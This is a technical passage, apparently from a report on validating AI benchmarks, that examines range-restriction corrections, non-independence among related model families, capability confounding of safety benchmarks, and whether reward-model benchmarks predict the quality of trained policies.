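In research on selection tests, corrected correlations are less biased than uncorrected ones even across a wide range of violated assumptions, according to *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*. This evidence comes mostly from people chosen for their high scores or grades. Researchers choose panels of AI policies less systematically, and the correction can then increase the error.

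The Case II correction assumes that the relationship is linear and extends the panel's line to policies that nobody tested. Suppose honesty training improves outcomes up to a certain benchmark score and has no effect beyond it. A panel of leading policies, all above that score, would show no correlation. The correction would leave it at zero, even if the correlation across all policies were strong.

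The Case II correction assumes constant scatter, so it overshoots if strong policies behave more predictably than weak ones. In the previous section's example, smaller scatter among the selected policies gave them a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.8 in the target population, and the correction raises it to 0.97.

The Case II correction assumes that the benchmark has no ceiling. When a benchmark is too easy, the leading policies all score just below 100%, and U, the ratio of the unrestricted to the restricted standard deviation, becomes very large. With U = 10, Case II raises a correlation of 0.3 to 0.95. But the scores are close together because the test cannot separate the policies, so a one-point gap near the ceiling may represent a much larger difference in behaviour than a one-point gap lower down.

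**A known basis for selection.** Panels often consist of models that are famous, cheap to run or already set up on a team's computers. Correcting for a narrow range can make the correlation in such a panel less accurate. In Sha and Zhao's leaderboard data, the correlation was about 0.5 across all models but −0.64 in a subset with many well-known ones. Case II never changes a correlation's sign, so it would have moved the subset's correlation even further from 0.5. Case III could have reversed the sign, but only if someone had measured whatever determined which models were in the subset.

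### Correcting for selection that nobody measured

Hunter, Schmidt and Le developed a method, which later authors call Case IV, for panels whose basis for selection is unknown. It starts from the fact that selection on another variable cannot depend on the random errors in the benchmark scores, so those errors stay as large as before. The spread of error-free scores has therefore narrowed more than the spread of measured scores.

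Case IV removes the noise, applies the Case II formula to the error-free values, and puts the benchmark's noise back. It requires u, as well as the benchmark's reliability in the target population and the outcome's reliability in the panel. The table shows Case IV applied to two examples. The first is Hunter and colleagues' main example, 425 studies of how well a US government test of mental ability predicted job performance. The second is the previous section's invented benchmark, whose correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.42 when the spread of measured scores halved but the noise stayed the same.

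| Step | Job test | Invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the panel | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Spread ratio u and target reliability | 0.67 and 0.81 | 0.50 and 0.90 |
| Divide by √(outcome reliability), 0.47 and 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Predictor's reliability in the panel, 1 − (1 − target reliability)/u² | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Divide by the square root of that reliability | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Spread ratio of error-free scores, √{[u² − (1 − target reliability)]/target reliability} | 0.57 | 0.41 |
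| Apply Case II with that ratio | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Multiply by √(target reliability) | 0.64 | 0.80 |

For the invented benchmark, Case IV recovers the true correlation, whereas Case II gives 0.68. For the job test, Hunter and colleagues report 0.66, slightly higher than the value calculated from these rounded averages. An earlier analysis using Case II estimated 0.54.

For a benchmark with thousands of items, noise from the choice of items is so small that Cases II and IV give nearly the same answer. The difference matters more for short benchmarks, but Case IV can also fail on them. With a reliability of 0.7, noise alone keeps u above 0.55. In a small panel, u can fall below that limit by chance, and the formula then requires the square root of a negative number.

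The main weakness of Case IV is its assumption that selection affects the outcome only through what the test measures. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that Case IV will generally correct too little if this assumption is false, but they cite simulations in which it still did better than Case II. *Revisiting Case IV* (2013) calls the assumption untestable, explains why it may be hard to satisfy, and argues that earlier simulations did not show the full bias.

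The assumption is particularly doubtful for AI policies. Leading models on a panel differ little in general capability, and capability can affect behaviour in many ways that a safety benchmark does not measure. In the honesty example, Case IV would give the same wrong answer as Case II, 0.69 instead of zero, even with perfectly reliable measurements.

### The dispute over corrections in hiring

Hunter and colleagues concluded that earlier research had underestimated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the field had instead been overestimating such correlations. Their revised estimates for most selection methods were 0.10 to 0.20 lower. The disagreement was about the value of U, not the algebra of the correction.

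Most hiring studies test people who already have the job. Employers usually chose them by another method, such as an interview, so the range of test scores narrowed only to the extent that the test correlates with that method. The highest such correlation Sackett and colleagues found was about 0.5. If an employer hires the top 30% of applicants by a method that correlates with the test at 0.5, the standard deviation of test scores falls by only about 10%. Hiring the top 30% by the test itself would cut it roughly in half.

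Researchers had nevertheless applied large corrections to these studies. One European review covered 120 studies, about 78% of which had tested existing employees. It had estimates of U for only 20 of the studies, and used the average of those estimates, 1.61, to correct the average correlation for all 120. Together with a correction for unreliable performance ratings, this correction raised the average from 0.29 to 0.62.

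Other researchers calculated U from the share of applicants hired, as though the test had been the only basis for hiring. Sackett and colleagues checked this approach against SAT scores at 174 American colleges. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54, but the actual average U was 1.2.

They also questioned the spread ratio of 0.67 that Hunter and colleagues used for their main result. A later set of 264 similar studies of the same test had a ratio of 0.94. Replacing 0.67 with 0.94 in the table above lowers the final estimate from 0.64 to 0.41. When U is unknown and most studies involve existing employees, Sackett and colleagues recommend no correction because they consider a slight underestimate better than a large overestimate.

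Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, replied that missing information about range restriction does not mean no restriction occurred. They cite an average spread ratio of around 0.70 for tests of cognitive ability, and older reviews that found similar correlations in studies of applicants and of employees. They recommend taking the standard deviation from national data on applicants and reducing it by an appropriate amount, estimated in one study at 10% on average for a cognitive test. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), a reply to a related critique, Sackett and colleagues said they do support corrections when the necessary information exists.

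Newer evidence suggests that corrections for a narrow range can be too large. In *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) identified one cause as using national figures instead of the spread among recent local applicants. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) compared applicants with concurrent samples in two local studies of 2,942 and 2,880 people. The correlations did not differ significantly, and correcting the concurrent samples would probably have overestimated how well the tests predicted outcomes for applicants.

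Sackett and colleagues' argument about spread also applies to panels of AI models. If a benchmark correlates with leaderboard scores at 0.5, choosing the top tenth of models on the leaderboard lowers the standard deviation of benchmark scores by only 11%. A team that assumed the models were selected on the benchmark itself would correct with a U of 2.4 instead of 1.12.

But the correlation can drop a lot even when benchmark scores lose little of their spread. Suppose the benchmark, the outcome and the leaderboard score all correlate at 0.5 in the target population. In the top tenth by leaderboard score, the correlation between benchmark and outcome is 0.37. Case II with the correct U of 1.12 raises it only to 0.41, because the selection also narrowed the range of outcomes. Case III, which also uses the leaderboard scores, recovers the full 0.5. Leaving the correlation uncorrected is therefore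 not always a minor error, and the leaderboard scores needed to correct it are often public.

### Which policies does the conclusion cover?

In hiring, the natural target population is the applicants for a particular job, but even this is hard to define. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* notes that people decide whether to apply partly by judging their own ability and qualifications, so applicants are already a selected group.

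AI policies have no equivalent of an applicant pool. Suppose a panel of leading models has a standard deviation of 4 points on a benchmark and a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome. The corrected correlation is 0.55 when the reference population is all models released that year, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and 0.79 when it is all models on a public leaderboard, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The leaderboard's spread depends on who chose to submit models, and a few hundred submissions of weak models would raise the corrected correlation further without any change to the benchmark.

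A company choosing among leading models does not need to correct the correlation. A correction makes sense for someone who wants to use the benchmark on a more varied group of models and can identify the models in that group. Measuring the spread of the group's benchmark scores is often feasible, because scores are much easier to collect than outcomes.

Regulators often want to know about future models, which are harder to correct for. Nobody can measure the spread of their scores yet, and those scores may fall outside the range of any current panel. A correction therefore depends on forecasting both the spread and how the models will behave.

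Researchers can avoid choosing a single target population by reporting the slope of the line and the scatter around it. Oh and colleagues point out that selection does not bias the slope if it was based on the benchmark score itself, or if the benchmark has no measurement error. For the report's eight invented policies, the outcome rises by 0.36 percentage points for each benchmark point, and individual outcomes scatter around the line by 3.9 points. If b is the slope, σ the scatter and S the standard deviation of benchmark scores in a reader's own target population, the correlation there is

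R = bS/√(b²S² + σ²)

This gives a correlation of roughly 0.35 for policies whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and 0.8 if the standard deviation is 15. The slope has a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.84, so with only eight policies it is unclear whether higher scores go with better outcomes.

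## Do related models count as separate observations?

Related models usually count for less than one observation each. The formulas for intervals and power assume that every policy in a panel is an independent draw from the target population, but models from one developer often share a base model, training data and safety training. If four models from the same developer score well on a benchmark and also behave well, the results may be four separate pieces of evidence that the benchmark works, or they may all reflect something the developer's models have in common.

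Models from different companies can be related too. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training one of Meta's Llama models on text from its own R1 model, so it is closely related to models from both companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. The models in a panel are therefore not fully independent, even if each comes from a different developer.

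### How much information related models carry

Suppose a panel of n models consists of families with m models each. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in a measurement that lies between families. Models in the same family are no more alike on that measurement than any others when the ICC is 0, and they have identical values when it is 1.

In standard units, the correlation in a panel is roughly the average of each model's score times its outcome. If scores and outcomes are unrelated and the models are independent, this average has a variance of about 1/n. Within a family, two models' scores correlate at ICC_x and their outcomes at ICC_y, so their products correlate at ICC_x·ICC_y. Each model has m − 1 relatives, which raises the variance to

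[1 + (m − 1)·ICC_x·ICC_y]/n

For 20 models in five families of four, with both ICCs at 0.7, the term in brackets is 1 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.47. The panel therefore carries about as much information as eight independent models (20/2.47). The table gives this effective number for other panels of 20.

| ICC of both measurements | Ten families of two | Five families of four | Two families of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
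| 0.3 | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 6 | 2 |

With 20 independent models, a correlation reaches significance at 0.44. If a benchmark and an outcome were unrelated, the correlation across five families of four models with ICCs of 0.7 would pass that threshold about a quarter of the time instead of 5%. An observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 independent models, but from −0.32 to 0.89 with eight. The second interval is only approximate because the variance formula is exact only for correlations near zero.

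Adding more models from the same developers soon stops helping. With ICCs of 0.7, five developers provide at most 5/0.49, or about ten, effective observations, however many models each one releases. The effective sample size doesn't shrink if families differ on only one of the two measurements, because the product of the ICCs is then zero.

Large collections of models often come mostly from a few families. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiled public scores for 84 models from 13 providers, and 63 of the models came from five providers. When families differ in size, m is the average size of a randomly chosen model's family, which is 11.2 here. The 84 models would count as about 14 separate observations if both ICCs were 0.7, and about 44 if both were 0.3.

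There is little evidence on how large the ICCs are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted models' missing scores from their other scores, then repeated this after hiding all other models from the same provider. The change in accuracy did not reach their significance threshold of 0.01, although one of the two p-values was 0.011. But most of their benchmarks test capabilities, and a developer's safety training might make its models more alike on alignment benchmarks. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) compared which adjectives in a prompt most affected different models. The only clear correlation was 0.44, between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini, but a single pair is weak evidence of a developer effect.

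### Resampling by developer

A team can account for families with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples developers, each with all of its models, instead of single models. Desai and colleagues did this with 53 models from 31 families. The same principle applies to studies of pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* analyses 703 pairs formed from 38 models. Because each model appears in 37 pairs, the paper computes its intervals by resampling models instead of pairs.

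The cluster bootstrap is unreliable with few developers, for the same reasons an ordinary bootstrap is unreliable with few policies. A resample of five developers contains 3.4 different ones on average, and about 10% of resamples contain only one or two. Even for a simple average of five normally distributed developer means, a nominal 95% percentile interval would be about 37% too narrow and would contain the true value about 85% of the time.

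Another check is to recompute the correlation leaving out one developer at a time. Suppose the eight invented policies came from four developers, who made A and B, C and D, E and F, and G and H. The Pearson correlation for all eight is 0.60. Leaving out each developer in turn gives 0.30, 0.64, 0.73 and 0.56, so removing A and B halves the correlation. The range from 0.30 to 0.73 is not a confidence interval, however. Any two of the four subsets share four of the eight policies, and dropping two policies out of eight can change a correlation this much even when all eight are independent.

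Researchers can also separate the correlation within model families from the correlation between them. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports a correlation for each family because families differ in architecture and training data, and those differences could account for the entire correlation across models.

Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) examines whether a language's type of affix goes with its type of adposition (a word such as "in"). In a statistical model with separate family and language effects, the correlation across language families was clearly positive. Within families, the estimate was 0.50, but the interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98, which is too wide to show whether the relationship also held among related languages.

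A within-family analysis subtracts each developer's average from its models' scores and outcomes. With 20 models in five families, this leaves as many degrees of freedom as 16 independent models would have, twice the effective number of models in the overall analysis. However, if 70% of the variance lies between families, the standard deviation within them is only 55% of the total, and the narrower range usually weakens the correlation. The result is also relevant to choosing among one developer's models rather than among all models. General capability can still produce a correlation within a family, because a developer's models differ in size and age.

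### General capability as a common cause

Newer and larger models score higher on almost every benchmark, so two otherwise unrelated benchmarks can correlate across a wide panel of models. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, 131 of 133 benchmarks correlated positively with a single measure of general capability.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far this applied to safety benchmarks. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varied most across models. This capability score accounted for 71% of the variance in the benchmark scores. They then calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

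| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives responses of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
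| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one, which they called safetywashing. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. However, with 26 independent models, a Spearman correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.69. That interval assumes independence, but some of their models were closely related, such as two sizes of Llama-3.

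Correlations this large with capability could make a validation study misleading. If two benchmarks are related only through capability, and the relationships are linear, their correlation is the product of their correlations with capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA would then correlate at 0.82 × 0.81 = 0.66 even if they had nothing else in common. TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test would correlate at −0.54, which might look like evidence that truthful models are more sycophantic.

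More recent studies have found similar patterns. Desai and colleagues reported in 2026 that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and for refusing too much were exceptions. Epoch AI notes that general capability correlates strongly with release date and training compute. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks into one scale, has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, partly because it is calculated from them.

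Release date is a useful stand-in for capability when developers do not publish model sizes. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, including four economic benchmarks meant to represent paid professional work or the use of software tools. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. In a three-factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor.

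Zhu then subtracted the part of each score that release date could predict and repeated the analysis. The largest factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop was −5.3 to 32.7 points. Some rows were the same model at different reasoning settings. Keeping one row per model left 89 rows and increased the drop to 24.1 points, so a few near-duplicates had changed the estimate considerably.

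A small set of models can make unrelated benchmarks look almost interchangeable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web-search agents. Only five models, all of them frontier models, had scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the correlation to this selection, because the strongest model overall tended to do best on both tests. Chance may also have contributed. If two normally distributed measures are unrelated, five models produce a correlation at least this far from zero about once in 800 tries, and 133 benchmarks make 8,778 pairs.

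### Partial correlation

Partial correlation estimates how closely a benchmark and an outcome are related among models of equal capability. It subtracts a straight-line prediction based on capability, g, from both measurements and correlates what is left. The formula is

r_xy·g = (r_xy − r_xg·r_yg) / √[(1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)]

where r_xg and r_yg are the correlations of the benchmark and the outcome with capability. The table shows what happens to a correlation of 0.7 between benchmark and outcome.

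| Correlation of both with capability | Partial correlation | Models needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 282 |

The adjustment reduces the effective sample size by only one for each variable it controls for. Power falls mainly because the remaining relationship is weaker. A study of 20 models can usually detect a raw correlation of 0.7, but if the benchmark and the outcome both correlate with capability at 0.8, it has almost no chance of showing that the benchmark improves on capability alone as a predictor of the outcome.

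Adjusting for capability can also remove too little. Suppose a benchmark and an outcome are related only through capability, and each correlates with it at 0.8. If noise makes up 20% of the variance in the capability score, a partial correlation of 0.26 remains, which could be mistaken for evidence of a separate safety trait. A single score may also miss part of what models share. Zeng and Papailiopoulos needed two factors to account for over 90% of the variance among models with complete scores.

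The choice of control variables depends on the question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* examines whether models that write differently make different mistakes. Its partial correlations control for each pair's average accuracy, the accuracy gap between the two models, and how similar their responses are in meaning. The correlations use ranks because the relationships with capability may not be linear. A later section describes how Wang and Han apply the methods in this section to agent-safety benchmarks.

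### The most a test can add beyond capability

In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) studied how well short word tests predict results on longer creative tasks. They tested 55 models from ten providers and measured capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. They calculated a semi-partial correlation, which removes capability from the outcome but not from the test.

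One of the tests, the Remote Associates Test, is to find a word that connects three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake". Its correlations with three creative-writing benchmarks were 0.62, 0.44 and 0.51. After adjustment they fell to between 0.08 and 0.28, and none was significant. Schapiro and colleagues conclude that the test is effectively a measure of general capability. Another test is to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Its correlations with the same benchmarks remained significant after adjustment, at 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68.

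The evidence against the Remote Associates Test is weaker than this contrast implies. Schapiro and colleagues note that their analysis of scientific ideas used 20 to 22 models and could detect only correlations of about 0.56 or more. A true correlation of 0.28 would be easy to miss in panels of this size. They also test a semi-partial correlation as if it were an ordinary one, so variation in Remote Associates scores due to capability counts as noise, which makes real effects harder to detect.

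They also derived a limit on the semi-partial correlation. If v is the raw correlation between test and outcome, assumed positive, and R is the correlation between the outcome and its prediction from capability, the semi-partial correlation cannot exceed

v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

The limit follows from treating correlations as cosines of angles. The angle between the test and the outcome has cosine v, and the angle between the outcome and the part of it that capability does not explain has cosine √(1 − R²). The angle between the test and that unexplained part is at least the difference between these two angles, so the test's correlation with that part is at most the cosine of the difference, which is the formula above.

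One of the creative-writing benchmarks correlated with MMLU-Pro at 0.87, so capability already explains about three-quarters of its variance. Even a test that predicted this benchmark perfectly would have a semi-partial correlation of only √(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49. At a raw correlation of 0.9, the limit is 0.82. A low semi-partial correlation therefore doesn't always mean the test is at fault. The ordinary partial correlation removes capability from both the test and the outcome, so it has no such ceiling and approaches 1 as the test's predictions become perfect.

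### Does adjustment remove a real effect?

The main objection to these adjustments is that capability may be part of the reason a benchmark works. Suppose capable models cause fewer accidents because they understand instructions better, and a safety benchmark tests that understanding. Adjusting for capability would then remove much of a real effect. Zhu acknowledges a similar problem with release dates. Newer models have better data, algorithms and training, so subtracting the trend also removes real improvement. Correlations alone cannot show whether capability is part of how understanding improves safety or a separate cause of high scores on both measures.

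Adjusting for capability still shows whether a benchmark adds information, whatever the causes are. Capability scores are already public for most models. If the partial correlation is zero, adding the safety benchmark to a straight-line prediction from capability does not improve the prediction, even if the raw correlation is high and reflects a real effect. Someone predicting accidents across models of very different capability can use the raw correlation, but someone choosing between equally capable models needs the partial correlation. Zhu makes a similar point about buyers, who usually choose between models released at about the same time.

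Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making such adjustments, because earlier norms of this kind were easily ignored. They recommend benchmarks designed to be unrelated to capability. Their example is calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, combines calibration with accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 0.96. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20.

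This solution limits prediction when the outcome depends on capability, because a benchmark unrelated to capability can predict only the part of the outcome that capability doesn't explain. If the outcome correlates with capability at 0.87, the benchmark's raw correlation with the outcome cannot exceed 0.49. Assuming normally distributed data, a user relying on the benchmark alone would then pick the better of two random models at most 66% of the time. To do better across a wide range of models, the user would have to combine the benchmark with a capability score.

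## Do reward-model benchmarks predict how good the trained policies are?

Benchmarks can identify reward models that are too bad to train with, and they predict fairly well which reward models are best at picking among finished responses. Among decent reward models, the scores poorly predict which will train the better policy. In one panel of reward models, the top scorer produced one of the worst policies. Most of the evidence comes from panels of 6 to 17 models.

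### Nine policies judged by people

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and validated it against people's votes. Part of the benchmark is a set of 16,038 pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users had voted on. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher.

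The nine policies in the validation all started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each was trained with a different reward model. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response that the reward model scored highest became the good example, and a randomly chosen lower-ranked response became the bad one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on such pairs, then made responses like the good examples more likely. Users compared the nine policies and a few unaltered models on Chatbot Arena for six days, casting 12,190 votes.

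| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes (%) | Arena rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3 | 1172 |

Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the ratings. With nine policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The reward model with the higher score would train the better policy in 57% of pairs if the true correlation were 0.22, and in 90% if it were 0.95.

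The correlation of 0.77 also depends on the version of the benchmark. The accuracies in the table give 0.71, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.93, while accuracy on hard prompts gives 0.75 and on coding prompts 0.79. Frick and colleagues compared at least 74 combinations of metric and prompt category on the same nine policies, so the highest correlations would probably be lower on new policies. They suggest judging reward models by their weakest categories because that raised the correlation to 0.80, but a gain of 0.03 on nine policies is no evidence for judging them this way.

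Much of the correlation comes from the two Athene reward models, which have the highest accuracies and were used to train the two best policies. Among the other seven, the correlation is 0.28, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.85. The benchmark may have ranked the best reward models correctly, but both came from the same developer, so this may be little more than one independent success.

Collecting more votes would hardly have helped. The nine ratings have a standard deviation of 17 points, and each has a standard error of about 5, so noise makes up only about 8% of their variance and would lower a correlation by about 4%. However, the policies were fairly similar. The best was rated 44 points above the worst, which means that users would prefer its response to the worst policy's about 56% of the time.

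### The negative correlation for RewardBench

Frick and colleagues also tested RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Its scores correlated negatively with the ratings of the trained policies. The researchers suggest that RewardBench no longer works for the best reward models.

With nine policies, even a correlation of −0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.87 to 0.25. Frick and colleagues also chose the nine reward models from RewardBench's high scorers, which narrows the range of scores. Suppose RewardBench scores correlate with policy quality at 0.7 across all reward models, and the scores of these nine have a quarter of the full spread. The expected correlation among the nine is then 0.24, and a sample of that size would show a negative correlation about 28% of the time. The observed negative correlation is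 therefore compatible with RewardBench being a useful benchmark.

Malik and colleagues provide a second test of both benchmarks, because they published scores on RewardBench, PPE and their own RewardBench 2 for the 17 reward models with which they trained policies. Among the 14 models that were not deliberately bad, RewardBench scores correlate at −0.81 with the trained policies' results (interval −0.94 to −0.49). PPE's human-vote accuracy, the kind of metric that did best in the first study, correlates at −0.29 (interval −0.71 to 0.28). PPE's strong correlation in the first study therefore did not recur with these models, though the two studies used different training methods and outcomes, so this is not an exact replication.

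### Why the results level off after training

Malik and colleagues trained all 17 policies from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the policy keeps generating new responses during training, unlike in DPO. The outcome was each policy's average score on nine tasks.

Twelve of the reward models matched the policy, because they came from the same line of models and were trained on similar prompts. Three of the twelve were the deliberately bad models, trained on data with the preferences reversed. The other five did not match, because three came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different descendant of the same base model, and two were trained only on a different set of prompts.

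Correlations calculated from the published scores vary widely between parts of this panel. The table also shows the correlation with best-of-16 selection, which involves no training.

| Reward models included | Number | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO | 95% interval for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| All except the worst | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 | −0.32 to 0.64 |
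| All except the three bad ones | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 |
| Matching the policy | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Matching, without the bad ones | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |

One reward model accounts for most of the 0.72 correlation across the full panel. It scored 6% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, and the policy trained with it scored 38, while the others scored between 54 and 61. The Spearman correlation for the same 17 reward models is −0.04.

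The evidence is much stronger for best-of-16 selection. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.91 if the models are independent. Some of them share base models and training data, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The nine good, matching reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, yet their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues interpret this as saturation, meaning that any decent reward model is good enough. Range restriction could also explain it, since the nine have only 31% of the spread of the twelve matching reward models. By the restriction formula, a correlation of 0.88 would fall to 0.51 in such a narrow panel, and with nine data points the observed correlation could easily be even weaker.

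The slope of the line distinguishes the two explanations, because selecting reward models by benchmark score would not change it. Across the twelve, the PPO result rises by 0.30 points for each benchmark point. At that slope, the nine policies would differ by about 5.5 points across their benchmark range. Their slope is −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, and even the upper limit implies a gain of less than one point across that range. Range restriction alone therefore cannot explain the plateau, which is real for this policy and these tasks.

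This result may still reflect the outcome measure more than the reward models. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each reward model over several training settings, which tends to even out the results. Two of the nine reward models have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. That gap is two-thirds of the range across all nine, so most of the differences among these policies could be noise, which no benchmark can predict. The nine reward models did differ in best-of-16 selection, where their performance had a correlation of 0.71 with RewardBench 2, although the weakest model accounts for much of that correlation.

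The mismatch between reward model and policy explains the negative correlation. In the cleanest comparison, three reward models had the same training data and settings. The two built from Tulu scored about 60 on RewardBench 2, and their policies averaged 59.9. The one built from Llama Instruct scored 69 on the benchmark and was slightly better at best-of-16 selection, but its policy scored only 56.4. With a larger training set, two reward models built from Llama Instruct again beat the one built from Tulu on the benchmark, but their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8, compared with 60.4 for the Tulu model's policy. The starting policy had scored 54.1, so training with the two Llama Instruct models barely improved it.

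A developer who picked the top scorer on RewardBench 2 would have got a policy that scored 54.5, worse than all but two of the 17. Within the nine good, matching reward models, RewardBench's correlation with the policies is −0.10, so its −0.81 across the 14 comes mainly from the difference between matching and mismatched reward models. The same thing may have happened in the study by Frick and colleagues, which used reward models from several model families but always used a Llama model as the policy.

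Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model. That advice fits their data, but it rests on five mismatched reward models and one starting policy.

### A panel in which only the noise differs

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the mismatch by training all their reward models from the same base model as the policy. They made ten reward models, reversing a different share of the preferences in the training data for each. They treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench prompts and compared the policy optimised for the proxy with one optimised for the true measure.

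The reward model's accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with the policy's result under best-of-n selection and 0.64 under PPO. A correlation of 0.64 would mean that the more accurate of two reward models gives the better policy about 72% of the time, though Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. After PPO, the policy from the most accurate copy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52. Always ranking second out of nine would give 0.50, and picking a copy at random would give 0.31 on average.

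The number of pairs makes these results look more precise than they are. If the 90 pairs were independent, the interval for 0.64 would run from 0.50 to 0.75. But each reward model appears in 18 pairs, so one unusual model would affect all 18. Ten independent observations would give an interval from 0.02 to 0.90, which is a more realistic guide to how much the result might change with ten new reward models.

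Wen and colleagues also calculated how accuracy should relate to the policy's result if a reward model's only fault were random noise. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with variances σ_r² and σ². When the policy gains one point of measured reward, its true reward then rises on average by

d = σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²)

Wen and colleagues computed the relationship between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple formula. The correlation between measured and true reward is √d, and accuracy is the chance that two responses have the same order on both. Dunlap's formula therefore gives

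accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

At 70% accuracy, only 35% of the measured gain is real. The share rises to 65% at 80% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy.

Wen and colleagues found that equally accurate reward models are not always equally useful, so noise is not the only problem. As they selected responses more aggressively, true quality hardly fell when the judge was the version with no reversed preferences. With a judge that had 15% reversed, quality eventually dropped for nearly all the copies, even those with similar accuracy. The reward models in this study were simpler than most, because their builders had added the errors at random. Real reward models often have systematic faults, such as a preference for long answers, which a policy can learn to exploit.

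Reward-model accuracy on mathematics prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the policy's mathematics results under best-of-n selection, but 0.15 under PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training, which would make accuracy on one subject a poor predictor of the policy's results on that subject.

### Why equal accuracy can lead to unequal policies

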